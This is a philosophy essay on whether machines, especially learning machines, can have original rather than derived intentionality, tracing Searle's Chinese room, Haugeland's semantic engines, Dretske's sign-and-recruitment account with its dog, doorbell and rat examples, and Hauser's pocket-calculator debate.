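# Whether learning machines acquire original rather than derived intentionality

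## 1980–1981: the charge that computers have only borrowed meaning

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not themselves about anything. The word has no special connection with intending to act. It comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and philosophers apply it to thoughts, hopes and fears as well as to sentences, maps and headlines.

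In 1980 John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, charged that a computer's internal states mean something only because people interpret them that way. Philosophers have argued since then over whether he was right or whether such states can be about things in their own right. Learning machines are the hard case because a programmer decides what each symbol stands for in an ordinary program, whereas a learning machine's internal states acquire their functions partly through the machine's own history. The American philosopher Fred Dretske answered Searle by proposing, from 1985 on, that such a history could give a state a meaning that no user conferred.

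### Original and derived intentionality

*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) describes how aboutness differs from ordinary relations. A person can want a two-ton diamond even if none exists, but nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist. Aboutness also depends on how its object is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a man who hopes that Jones will marry his sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will. Franz Brentano, who brought the medieval term "intentionality" back into philosophy in the nineteenth century, held that all and only mental phenomena have intentionality, and that nothing physical could. Searle, by contrast, holds that the brain is physical and produces intentionality, so his dispute with computer scientists is over which other physical things could do the same.

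Printed words are also about things, and it seems easy to explain why. A printed sentence about Napoleon's exile to Elba is about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use such marks to share them. This is derived intentionality, the aboutness that a thing has only because someone with thoughts uses or interprets it that way. The belief that Napoleon went to Elba seems different, since nobody has to read a belief for it to be about Napoleon. Original intentionality is aboutness that a state has in its own right, without an interpreter or user to confer it. Searle calls it "intrinsic" intentionality.

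To consider whether a computer's intentionality is original or derived, Dennett and Haugeland start from an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device that people designed for their own use. They then imagine the text stored in a computer, with the index turned into a system that answers typed questions. A naive user might think somebody was answering, but the system is still a tool, and its aboutness is still a by-product of what people do with it. A chess computer also has a goal, to beat its opponent, and internal states that represent the position on the board. But its makers gave it the goal, so the same verdict seems to follow. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but add that "it is not really an argument". They are right, because the examples add one feature after another to a book, and the reader agrees each time that the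 result is still a tool without learning which missing feature keeps it one.

### Indication, function and error

Explaining original intentionality without presupposing minds requires a relation that already exists in nature. The usual starting point is indication, or natural meaning, in which one condition reliably goes with another, as smoke goes with fire. This relation exists whether or not anyone notices it. Under Dretske's strict definition, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), an event of type R indicates that a condition C obtains if and only if C does obtain and the probability of C, given R, is one, so long as certain background conditions hold.

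By definition, R indicates C only if C obtains, so smoke cannot falsely indicate fire. Suppose a theatre's smoke machine fills the street with smoke and a neighbour calls the fire brigade. The smoke does not indicate fire, and the only error is in the neighbour's belief. Because a belief can be about a fire and still be wrong, aboutness must involve more than indication.

A function is what an item is for. A pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why doctors can call the gland damaged. Philosophers who explain meaning by function usually hold the etiological account, on which an item's history determines what it is for. On this account, hearts are for pumping blood because natural selection preserved earlier hearts for pumping it. On some versions, the selection can happen through learning within a single life. Artefacts have functions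 too, and a laptop's trackpad is for moving the cursor because a designer meant it to be. But a designer's intention is itself about something, so a theory that explained original intentionality by functions that designers confer would be circular, and a computer's most obvious functions all come from designers.

A state misrepresents when it is about something and gets it wrong. Many philosophers treat the capacity for such error as the test of whether a state represents anything. Joan glimpses a small fox and believes that a cat is there. If a belief were about whatever causes it, her belief would mean "a cat or a small fox is here", and it would be true. Every apparent error would turn out to be true in the same way. Functions offer a way out, because a state whose function is to indicate cats can occur when no cat is there, and it then fails at its function as a damaged gland does. Teleosemantic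 theories build on this idea and hold that a state's content depends on functions, usually etiological ones.

### Searle's room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, targeted the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, who wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, readers answer no, though the story doesn't say. Schank's program could also answer no, because it held a stored "script" of what normally happens in restaurants. Searle accepted such programs as tools for psychology, a use he called weak AI. He objected to strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it.

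Searle's test was to imagine doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to those he receives. He recognises the symbols by their shapes alone. The people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". Eventually he gets so quick at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that no one outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

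The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which serve as the experiment's control. Judged from outside, his answers are equally good in both languages, but he knows that the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea what the Chinese one is about.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* the narrow form of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

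1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Many critics, including Haugeland, grant that the man understands no Chinese but reply that he is only one component of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rule books and scratch paper, does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. This answer is less conclusive than Searle thought, because a person can contain a process without being able to do what the process does. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of the brain may solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although we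 could not solve them ourselves.

Searle also had a broader argument that does not rely on the man's testimony in the same way. By 1984 he was stating it in three premises: programs are purely formal, working on symbols by shape and order (syntax); minds have contents (semantics); and syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it. He concluded that no program is enough, by itself, for a mind. The charge about borrowed meaning is already explicit in the 1980 paper, where Searle writes that whatever intentionality computers appear to have exists "solely in the minds" of their programmers and users. A computer asked for two plus two will print "4", but the numeral stands for a number only to the people at the keyboard.

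Searle accepts that machines can think, since he holds that brains are machines and that they think. In the published abstract, he bases his argument on two propositions: that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, and that running a program never is. Anything else that produced intentionality would, on his view, need causal powers equal to the brain's. Martians made of different stuff might have them, and he treats that as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could run on some chemistry other than chlorophyll's. He compares simulating understanding to simulating lactation, which nobody expects to produce milk. The comparison helps his case only if understanding is more like milk than like, say, addition, where a good enough simulation of the process seems to be the process. He gives no independent reason to think so, and he never says which causal powers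 produce intentionality.

### Meaning and consciousness

The argument draws on both meaning and consciousness, which can be separated. The premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics concerns whether rules for handling shapes could make the shapes stand for anything, and one could ask that about a creature with no experience. The premise that Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese depends on consciousness, because the evidence for it is that he looks at the symbols and is aware of no meaning.

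Daniel Dennett later objected that Searle had confused meaning with awareness of meaning, and so mistook an argument that syntax cannot produce awareness of meaning for an argument that it cannot produce meaning. Searle had partly foreseen this. He wrote in 1980 that the symbols have no interpretation as far as the computer is concerned, so its problem is not a lack of further information about what they mean. The Chinese room cannot establish this, because the only way to detect meaning in the room is through the man's awareness. By 2010 Searle was describing the conclusion as one about both consciousness and intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support this extension. He came to hold that a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. If he is right, no theory of functions or learning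 could give a machine original intentionality unless it also gave the machine consciousness. But this is an additional thesis, and someone can reject it while accepting everything that happens in the Chinese room.

### The robot reply

In one reply that Searle heard at Yale, the computer is put inside a robot with a television camera to see with and arms and legs to act with, so that it can walk about, hammer nails and eat. On this view, the robot would understand because its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for.

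Searle first noted that anyone who adds causal relations with the outside world concedes that cognition is more than the manipulation of symbols. He then argued that the addition achieves nothing. He imagined himself inside the robot in place of its computer. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors in the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes to shapes. He concluded that the robot "has no intentional states at all" and moves about only because of its wiring and its program.

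This is the weakest step in the paper. The revised experiment shows that the man does not learn what the symbols are about, but the reply was a claim about the robot, not the man. Jerry Fodor, who defended the view that thinking is computation, made this point in a commentary the same year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of causal connection, but that this does not rule out other kinds. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

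If a symbol arrives only when a hamburger is in front of the camera, it indicates a hamburger, even if the man inside the robot does not know this. Searle could reply that this standard is far too easy to meet. A thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature, and the computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought any theory with this result refuted itself. He has a point, because indication leaves no room for error. The robot's defender therefore needs a condition that is stricter than a reliable link with hamburgers but does not require a man inside who knows what hamburgers are.

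The only learning in Searle's Chinese room is that the man gets faster at following the rules. Programmers write those rules and make any improvements to them. The philosopher Tim Crane remarked in 1991 that if Searle memorised the rules and began to act among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. No doubt he would, but he already has a mind. A procedure for learning is itself a program, and the man could follow it too, using further rules to revise his rule book without knowing what either concerned. Searle lists learning, along with perception and understanding, among the things that a brain's biology makes possible. An answer to him therefore has to explain what learning changes in the relation between an internal state and what it is supposed to be about, rather than merely observe that a machine learns.

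### Haugeland's semantic engines

The American philosopher John Haugeland took up the same questions in *Semantic engines* (1981), his introduction to the anthology *Mind Design*. The essay's title has often led readers to expect a plainer verdict than it contains. Haugeland wanted to explain what a computer is and why anyone would think that a mind is one. Searle's paper also reappeared in the anthology, according to the bibliography at Philosophie.ch.

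Haugeland describes a formal system as a game in which someone moves tokens by rules. To define one is to specify the tokens, the starting position and the moves that each position allows. In peg solitaire, the only legal move is to jump a peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and remove the neighbour. The pegs' colour and price make no difference to the game, and neither do outside events such as a fire in the building. The same game could be played with marbles, or with helicopters on a big enough board. Haugeland holds that computers are automatic formal systems, which are physical devices that make the moves without a player, like a chess set whose pieces move themselves.

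This definition makes no reference to meaning. Considered as formal systems, algebra and logic are as meaningless as solitaire. Tokens get their meaning from an interpretation, a systematic specification of what they stand for. Haugeland describes interpretations as extraneous "add ons" that make no formal difference. Computers are more than toys because people can find rules and interpretations that suit each other. If the rules lead from true statements only to true statements, a machine that starts with truths will print only truths, although meanings play no part in its workings. Haugeland adopts Dennett's term "semantic engine" for an automatic formal system with a fitting interpretation.

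To show what makes an interpretation fit, he imagines finding a machine that prints strings of numerals and arithmetical signs. Read in the ordinary way they are gibberish, or "arithmetic salad". But the ordinary reading is only one code among many. The ten digits and five signs can exchange their usual meanings in more than a trillion ways, and Haugeland tries two of them. In both, "1" stands for "equals". In the first code "5" stands for "divided by", "=" for nine and "÷" for eight; in the second, "5" stands for "plus", "=" for one and "÷" for two. With the other marks reassigned in the same fashion, four of the machine's outputs come out like this:

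| As printed | Under the first code | Under the second code |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| = ÷ 3 − 1 − 8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| 8 4 − 1 × 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

The first code produces strings in the form of equations, all wildly false, while the second produces truths. Haugeland thinks the first is hardly an interpretation, because to interpret something is to make sense of it, and constant random falsehood makes no sense.

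The marks have no intrinsic connection to either code, and the machine would not change if its finder switched codes. Searle could accept all of that, but the second code is not arbitrary. Suppose the machine prints "7401" and pauses. Under the first code this begins "1 × 4 =", and the reader cannot guess what comes next because that code's equations are false at random. Under the second it begins "9 − 6 =", so the reader can predict the next mark, "×", which stands for three. A code that lets the reader predict marks from numbers, and numbers from marks, captures a relation that existed before anyone read the output.

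Searle's remark that a computer's meaning is all in its users' minds is therefore too hasty, since users who adopted the first code would be getting something wrong. But even a non-arbitrary reading is still an interpretation of the printed strings, and any other subject matter with the same structure as arithmetic would fit them just as well. The example gives no reason to think that the machine means numbers, or anything else, by its marks.

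Arithmetic is also a special case, because only truth matters there. For a machine that converses or moves about, Haugeland asks that its outputs make reasonable sense given its inputs and its other outputs. One of his conditions concerns a robot's sensors and limbs. If a token regularly appears when a rabbit runs by, an interpretation on which it reports a flaming giraffe is probably a bad one. Haugeland therefore treats a camera as part of what determines which reading of the symbols is correct, whereas Searle had treated it as a source of more meaningless symbols.

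### What a machine might lack

Haugeland waits until the last pages to ask whether a semantic engine could really understand anything, and he separates two ways of denying it. Critics using the "hollow shell" strategy accept that the machine might act just like someone who understands, but argue that it would still be a sham because it lacked some further ingredient, X. Those using the "poor substitute" strategy deny that the machine will ever act that well. Haugeland compares the first strategy to holding that no drink made from coal tar would be wine, whatever it tasted like, and the second to holding that nobody will get coal tar to taste like wine.

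Searle's argument is of the hollow-shell kind, since he stipulates perfect answers from the start. Haugeland considers three candidates for X, and the first is consciousness. He grants that cognitive science has almost nothing to say about consciousness but adds that nobody else has much to say either, so it is hard to be sure that understanding requires consciousness or that machines will never have it. His second candidate is "original intentionality." As he states it, the charge is that computers mean nothing by their tokens, any more than books do, and that the tokens mean only what we say they mean.

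He then asks what original intentionality requires. Leaving magic aside, he thinks it must depend on whether a thing has a suitable structure or suitable dispositions, relative to its environment. He finds it hard to see how these could be unsuitable in a robot that always acted intelligently, showed motives of its own and responded to challenges. A book pays no attention to the sentences printed in it, which is one reason we credit them to the author. Such a robot, by contrast, would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when the evidence went against them, which would suggest that the opinions were its own.

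Searle had considered nearly the same robot and agreed, up to a point. If its behaviour matched a human being's, he wrote, we would find it rational to credit it with intentionality, until we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. Haugeland and Searle disagree about this last condition. Searle thinks that once we know the mechanism, we no longer have a reason to speak of opinions. But a complete account of a person's neurons would also explain that person's movements without mentioning opinions, and Searle does not conclude that people have none. To distinguish the two cases, he has to appeal to causal powers of the brain that he does not specify. Haugeland's test relies on how the robot would behave, and he does not explain why defending an opinion should make its content original rather than merely make the robot look as though it had one. He claims only that the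 behaviour "would suggest" that the opinions are the robot's own.

The last candidate is caring, the idea that a system means nothing by its words unless it has a stake in them. Haugeland was not persuaded by this one either. He observed that if cognitive science is right, people are semantic engines that care about things. He added that it would be hard to dismiss a robot as unfeeling if it seemed hurt by being called that. In 1981 he left the idea as an intuition that its defenders still had to justify, though by 2002 he was arguing that genuine intelligence requires a kind of commitment in how one lives.

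He thought the other criticism much likelier to succeed. Computers did well where the relevant considerations were few and well defined, as in formal games and narrow technical tasks, and he suspected that they would never even seem to have people's full range of common sense and values. He presented this as a bet that had not yet been settled. This criticism has held up less well than the questions he set aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that by 2022 language models could write college-level essays and pass exams for entry to the professions. The evidence about everyday language is therefore now mixed, whereas in 1981 it all counted against computers. As machines perform better, the dispute increasingly returns to the hollow shell criticism and the question of what X might be.

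Neither Searle nor Haugeland explains what a machine would need for its states to mean something to it. Searle requires causal powers equal to those of a brain but does not identify them. Haugeland requires a suitable structure, "whatever exactly that is". Neither gives any weight to whether an engineer installed these powers or this structure or the machine acquired them in use.

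## 1985: Dretske's "Machines and the Mental"

In his 1985 address to the American Philosophical Association, *Machines and the mental*, Fred Dretske discussed what computers would need in order to think. Like Searle, Dretske (1985) denied that the computers of the day had thoughts, but for a different reason. Searle had appealed to causal powers of the brain that he did not identify. Dretske thought that computers lacked a certain connection between what their internal states mean and what they do, and he tried to say what that connection is.

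### Something essential

Dretske began by noting that he could not speak Turkish, understand James Joyce or recognise a nasturtium, yet was still a thinking being. Likewise, a list of skills that machines lack would not show that they do not think. He claimed that even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential, rather than a specialised skill or piece of knowledge.

Dretske did not think that a computer's lack of feelings settled the matter either. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, quote a passage from page 24 in which he observes that we don't deny that people can love because they can't do differential calculus. He asks why a computer's lack of love, nausea or indigestion should count against its ability to solve a problem or follow a story. This left him with a harder task than the usual critic of computers, because he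 had to show that they fail at things they seem to do well. On page 25 he writes that once a machine has any real mental ability, even just the ability to add, the barriers between minds and machines "have been breached", and there is no reason to think that the remaining ones will stay up.

A year later, in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) denied that computers can even add. He distinguished between what people do with instruments and what the instruments themselves do. A person can pay a bill with a pen, but the pen only leaves ink on a cheque. Dretske argued that a computer, too, only manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. The distinction alone does not prove this, since a shopkeeper who hires a bookkeeper to total the accounts is using the bookkeeper, who nevertheless adds. Dretske's case therefore depends on his further claim that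 symbols truly carry information only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them. A bookkeeper's numerals meet this condition, but he thought a calculator's do not.

This denial mattered for the theory of human minds too. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, explains that many psychologists and philosophers had come to think of mental processes as computations. Dretske and Jerry Fodor both replied that a computer's operations count as inference or addition only if its states have content, and that these states owe their content to programmers and users. If so, the comparison with computers cannot explain how thoughts come to be about things, because the programmers and users must already have thoughts about things. Dretske wanted an account of mind that was continuous with science, so he needed a source of meaning that did not depend on a user.

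### Symbols that are signs

On page 29, in another passage that Hauser and Rapaport quote, Dretske says that for anything to manipulate symbols, some of its symbols must be "actual signs of the conditions they signify". Correlations between these symbols and the world would then give them "an intrinsic meaning". He uses "sign" to mean an indicator, in the way that smoke indicates fire.

If someone tests a computer by typing in "It is raining in Leeds", the computer stores a sentence about rain, but the stored pattern does not depend on the weather. If an engineer connects the computer to a rain gauge in Leeds, so that a certain pattern appears when and only when rain falls there, that pattern is a sign of rain whether or not anybody reads it. A machine can therefore meet the requirement if it has suitable sensors.

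Dretske thus accepted part of the robot reply. Searle had rejected it because the man doing the computer's job would not know where the camera's symbols came from, but Dretske's requirement does not depend on what anyone inside the machine knows. On his view, the camera gives some symbols a meaning that no programmer assigned. But this meaning is only indication, which Dretske did not think was enough for thought.

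### The dog and the person

To explain what else thought requires, Dretske compared a dog with a person. The German philosopher Ansgar Beckermann quoted this part of the address at length in a critical 1989 article, *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("Understanding Meaning as a Mark of the Mental"). As Beckermann describes the case, the police have trained a dog to bark or wag its tail when it smells marijuana in travellers' luggage. The officer sees the tail move and concludes that the suitcase contains marijuana. Dretske asks whether the dog believes this too.

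Dretske denies that the dog believes marijuana is present, though he recognises that this is not obvious. Some condition in the dog's nervous system occurs when marijuana is nearby, so it is a sign of marijuana, and the same condition makes the dog's tail move. On page 30 Dretske asks why this is not enough to credit the dog with the belief. He answers that the dog has the senses needed to detect the drug but lacks the conceptual or cognitive abilities needed to believe it is there. He then tries to explain what the dog lacks, and he applies the explanation to machines as well.

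When Dretske smells marijuana, he wags his finger to signal that he has noticed it. Like the dog, he is in a neural condition that means marijuana is present, and this condition leads to a movement. But he says on pages 30 and 31 that the meaning of his condition produces his movement. The dog's condition has the same content and makes its tail wag, "but it isn't this content that wags the tail".

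A heavy dictionary can hold a door open, but it would do so equally well if every page were blank, so its definitions don't help explain why the door stays open. Dretske thinks the meaning of the dog's neural state likewise plays no part in explaining what that state does. His second requirement, then, is that the meaning of a system's internal signs must help explain what the system does. A machine with sensors could have all the right signs and still fail to meet this requirement.

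### The beam balance and the doorbell

One could object that meaning never produces movement, even in people. Nerve impulses make muscles contract because of their physical properties. What a neural state indicates depends on how states of that type correlate with conditions elsewhere in the world, and it is hard to see how such a correlation could affect a muscle.

Dretske anticipated the objection and answered it on page 31 with the example of a beam balance. If someone puts a bowling ball on one side and a basketball on the other, the difference in their weights is "causally responsible" for the beam tipping, even though this difference is not a third object on the balance and neither ball has it alone. He concluded that the correlations that make up a sign's meaning can likewise affect how a system processes the sign.

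The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a relation can never make a causal difference, but it is less helpful in explaining how a correlation could make one. Both balls press on the balance at the same time, so their weights can jointly move the beam. The correlation between a smell and a drug, however, is spread over many occasions, and on any one of them the nose receives only the current smell. The correlation can therefore affect what someone does now only if it has already changed something in that person.

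Dretske's next example, the doorbell, provides the missing step. The ringing means that someone is at the door because it correlates with people coming to the door. Dretske says that exposure to this correlation, "either directly or indirectly", changes whether the internal sign of a ringing bell activates motor neurons and, if so, which ones.

When a doorbell rings, someone who has lived in the house for years gets up to open the door, but a visitor who has never come across a doorbell does not. Both hear the same sound, so the sound cannot explain the difference. The resident responds differently because rings have gone with visitors on many past occasions, and those experiences have changed what the sound makes the resident do. The correlation between rings and visitors is what gives the ring its meaning, so Dretske counts this as a case in which the meaning, "and not the sign itself,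 helps to explain the behavior".

So exposure to a correlation gives the bell's meaning its effect on behaviour, but this makes the effect less direct than Dretske's description of his own finger-wagging suggests. Suppose that a short circuit rings the bell tonight when nobody is outside. This ring does not mean that someone is at the door, in the strict sense in which smoke means fire, yet the resident will get up just as before. The earlier rings that accompanied visitors explain the movement, and what tonight's ring indicates makes no difference to it. Beckermann argued on related grounds that a sign's having a meaning never causes human or animal behaviour. Dretske developed his own answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which described learning as recruiting an internal indicator to control movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*,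 the book refined his earlier treatment of content, and its more detailed theory should not be read back into the doorbell example.

### The dog has learned too

The doorbell example is also a problem for what Dretske says about the dog. The dog had to learn to wag its tail at marijuana, since the smell presumably produced no such movement before training. Its trainers encouraged wagging at this smell, and not at the smell of soap, because this smell correlates with marijuana. The correlation therefore helps to explain why the dog's internal sign of marijuana now activates the neurons that move its tail. If this sort of history allows the bell's meaning to explain why the resident opens the door, it should allow the meaning of the dog's state to explain the wagging.

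Beckermann made a similar point with a dog, Hasso, who has often heard a bell when his full bowl was in the kitchen and now runs there whenever it rings. By the standard of the doorbell example, the bell's meaning guides Hasso, although Dretske had just said that meaning doesn't guide dogs.

Dretske could say that the police dog learned a different correlation. It may have learned that wagging at a certain smell brings a reward, while only its trainers knew or cared that the smell comes from a drug. The dog might then expect a biscuit without believing anything about marijuana. This is a reasonable account of the dog's beliefs, but it abandons Dretske's explanation, which was that the dog is in a state with the same content as his own and that this content does not control its tail. If the dog's state means that a reward is available, and this meaning helps explain the wagging, then the dog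 meets his requirement and merely has different thoughts from the police officer.

He could also say that the trainers' understanding explains the wagging. They knew what the smell indicated and shaped the dog accordingly, much as an engineer who knows that smoke indicates fire connects a smoke sensor to a siren. But Dretske allows for indirect exposure to a correlation, presumably with cases in mind such as a guest who has never heard the bell but learns from the host what it means. The host's understanding partly explains why the guest goes to the door, but the bell's meaning still guides the guest, so it is unclear why the trainers' understanding should count against the dog.

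His remark about conceptual abilities may be closer to the truth. A belief about marijuana might require a creature to know something about plants or drugs, or to do more with the information than make one movement. But this would be a further condition on belief, and the doorbell example does not supply it, because the resident also makes a single movement, going to the door, in response to a single sound.

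The simplest solution is to give up the claim that meaning has no role in explaining what a trained dog does. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) took Dretske's analysis of mental representation to suggest that ordinary conditioning involves such representation. They included both classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event goes with another, and operant conditioning, in which it learns from the consequences of its actions. On that analysis, the police dog's training would give it mental representations. They thought the analysis fitted the known physiology of conditioning but missed necessary features of representation in human beings.

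### Hauser's pocket calculator

The philosopher Larry Hauser criticised the other half of Dretske's account, the requirement that some symbols be actual signs. At a meeting in Chicago in April 1991, he argued that his pocket calculator, which he called Cal, thinks, because calculating is thinking and Cal calculates. He claimed only that Cal has at least one mental ability, not that it is conscious or has a self.

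Hauser thought Dretske's objection was better than Searle's. He suspected that Searle's charge of borrowed meaning only restates the claim that computers have no conscious experience, and he pointed out that nobody can observe whether anyone else has any. Dretske proposed a difference that other people can check. The sight or sound of a dog can lead a person to think about dogs, whereas a computer may store the statement that all dogs are animals without any such connection to dogs. Hauser accepted that this difference was real but insisted that any test must apply as strictly to people as to machines.

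Dretske then argued that people do not need such connections for everything they can talk about. Someone blind from birth cannot see red but can know that fire engines are red, that red is a colour, and that colours relate to sight much as tones do to hearing. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote books full of words for things she could not see or hear, and it would be absurd to say that most of these words meant nothing to her.

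This is a strong objection to the view that each word needs its own perceptual link, but Dretske required only that *some* of a system's symbols be actual signs. The computer scientist William Rapaport, who commented on Hauser's talk, pointed out that even Keller had causal connections with the world through touch. Hauser allowed that a person might need a few such connections to mean anything by any word. Keller's case therefore does not refute Dretske, but it does show that he needs an account of how words get their meaning when the speaker has never seen, heard or touched the things they stand for. If most of Keller's vocabulary could get its meaning through other words, a machine might need only a few sensors.

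Hauser's second argument concerned numbers. Nobody can see or touch the number two, and numbers do not cause anything, so no numeral can be a sign of a number the way smoke is a sign of fire. Hauser thought the only plausible reply for a defender of Dretske was that people connect numerals with the world by counting. To mean two by "2", a person would have to be able to produce "2" reliably when presented with pairs of things. But a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths, or the times they carried a digit in mental arithmetic. If such modest links are enough for a person, Hauser argued, they should be enough for a calculator that can count presses of its keys. Cal could then mean two by "10", the binary numeral for two.

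Rapaport replied that Cal cannot count key presses, since it is only a pocket calculator. Still, he thought it had a relevant kind of intentionality, because it connects the numerals on its buttons and display with internal structures that play the role of numbers, though he admitted that these structures were arguably just more numerals. *Syntactic semantics* (Rapaport 1988) had similarly answered Searle and Dretske by arguing that the semantics needed to understand language is itself a kind of symbol manipulation, and so is available to computers. Dretske would not have been satisfied, because connections among a calculator's own parts do not make any of its symbols a sign of something outside it.

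Rapaport concluded that Cal thinks only in a minimal sense, comparable to the sense in which a thermostat has beliefs. Hauser replied that having fewer mental abilities is not the same as having them in a different sense. Lake Michigan contains more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. Rapaport also asked how simple a calculator could become before it stopped thinking. One of his examples was a card with "2 + 3 =" written on the front and "5" on the back. He suggested that the boundary might lie between devices that run programs and objects that merely have writing on them. Dretske had a reason to put the card and the calculator on the same side of the boundary, since both give the right answer because somebody who understood arithmetic arranged it.

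Dretske's requirement that meaning help to explain behaviour, which Hauser did not discuss, gives Dretske a better reply than the requirement Hauser did discuss. Suppose that a manufacturer builds an improved Cal that really does count key presses. After two presses, one of its internal registers shows "10", so this pattern is a sign of two key presses. The designers had this correlation in mind when they decided what the pattern should cause. But the calculator's circuits were complete when it left the factory, and the correlation has never changed them. If a fault made the register skip every third press, the calculator would go on using "10" exactly as before, however long people used it. The pattern would have a meaning, but this meaning would not explain the calculator's behaviour in the way that the doorbell's meaning explains the resident's.

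This reply could explain how exposure to pairs of key presses, or pairs of apples, connects a symbol with pairs, but not how the symbol comes to stand for the number two, which has no location and no effects. The same problem arises for a child who learns to count, so Dretske could not use it against calculators without also raising doubts about people.

The reply also depends on Cal not learning. Suppose a different calculator had circuits that changed with use, so that its "10" came to control what it does because that pattern had accompanied two key presses. It would have the kind of history that Dretske relied on in the doorbell example. He could still deny that it thinks, as he denied that the trained dog has a belief about marijuana, but he would need a different reason from the one he gave for distinguishing a person from a detector.

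## 1988–1992: how learning is supposed to give a state its own meaning

Three years after denying that the police dog believed anything about marijuana, Dretske published *Explaining Behavior* (1988), whose theory allows that a rat in a cage can acquire at least a simple belief. The dog's history of training had been a difficulty for his earlier address, but the book made that kind of history the source of meaning. Dretske now held that a state inside an animal comes to be about something when learning gives it control over a movement because of what it indicates.

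The book's subtitle, *Reasons in a World of Causes*, refers to the problem of how reasons and physical causes can both explain what someone does. Suppose Fred gets up from his chair and walks to the kitchen. If asked why, he will say he wanted a drink and thought there was a beer in the fridge. But nerve impulses made his leg muscles contract, and a physiologist could trace every one of them without mentioning what he wanted or thought. Dretske wanted both explanations to be true, so he needed them to explain different things.

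### Triggering causes and structuring causes

If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves but she hasn't done anything. If she turns the steering wheel to avoid a child, the main cause of the movement is inside her. Dretske concluded from cases like these that behaviour is a process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M, and that the movement is only the last stage of that process.

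So someone who asks "Why did she do that?" may want to know either the triggering cause, which sets the process off now, or the structuring cause, which explains why the process is wired so that C leads to M rather than to some other movement or to none.

Lockery and Stich illustrate the difference with a garage door. You are sitting in a friend's house on a warm day when the garage door opens by itself. The rising temperature has bent a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip has closed a circuit, and the current has started the door's motor. That is the triggering explanation. However much electrical detail it included, you still wouldn't learn why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door, which is probably what you want to know. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out in hot weather, or somebody did it as a joke.

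Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that a structuring cause is an ordinary triggering cause of something earlier, namely the wiring. Your friend's work with a screwdriver triggered the connection that now lets a warm day open the door. Dretske proposed that reasons are structuring causes too. What a state means helps to explain how the animal came to be wired, and physiology explains the rest.

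### How learning recruits an indicator

His standard case is a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a light, a lever and a food dispenser. He applies the theory to the rat in four steps.

1. The light comes on (condition F), and some state of the rat's visual system (C) indicates that it is on. At this stage C has no effect on what the rat does with the lever.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever (movement M) while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing in the dark brings nothing.
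3. After enough repetitions, C causes M. The rat's nervous system also contains indicators of sounds and smells, but none of them gains control of the lever, because the food never depended on what they indicate.
4. Since C now causes M because C indicates F, indicating F has become what C is for.

Dretske called the third step recruitment. C acquires meaning at the fourth, because it can now fail at its job. During training, C occurred only when the light was on, but that may change. If a blow to the head later produces C in the dark, the rat misrepresents the light as being on.

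Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, gives the example of his cat Zoey. As a kitten, she found food whenever she checked her dish after hearing food poured into it, and she now comes running at the sound. If the sound of pouring marbles sets off the same internal state, she will come running and find no food. The state then misrepresents the sound of marbles, because its function is to indicate the sound of food.

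Dretske adopted Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong's idea that beliefs are maps by which we steer. Zoey's state fits that description in a small way, since it carries information about her surroundings and controls where she goes. He was willing to call such a state a belief, or at least a proto-belief. On his account, a creature has a basic desire for food if it tends to form links between indicators and movements when those movements result in food.

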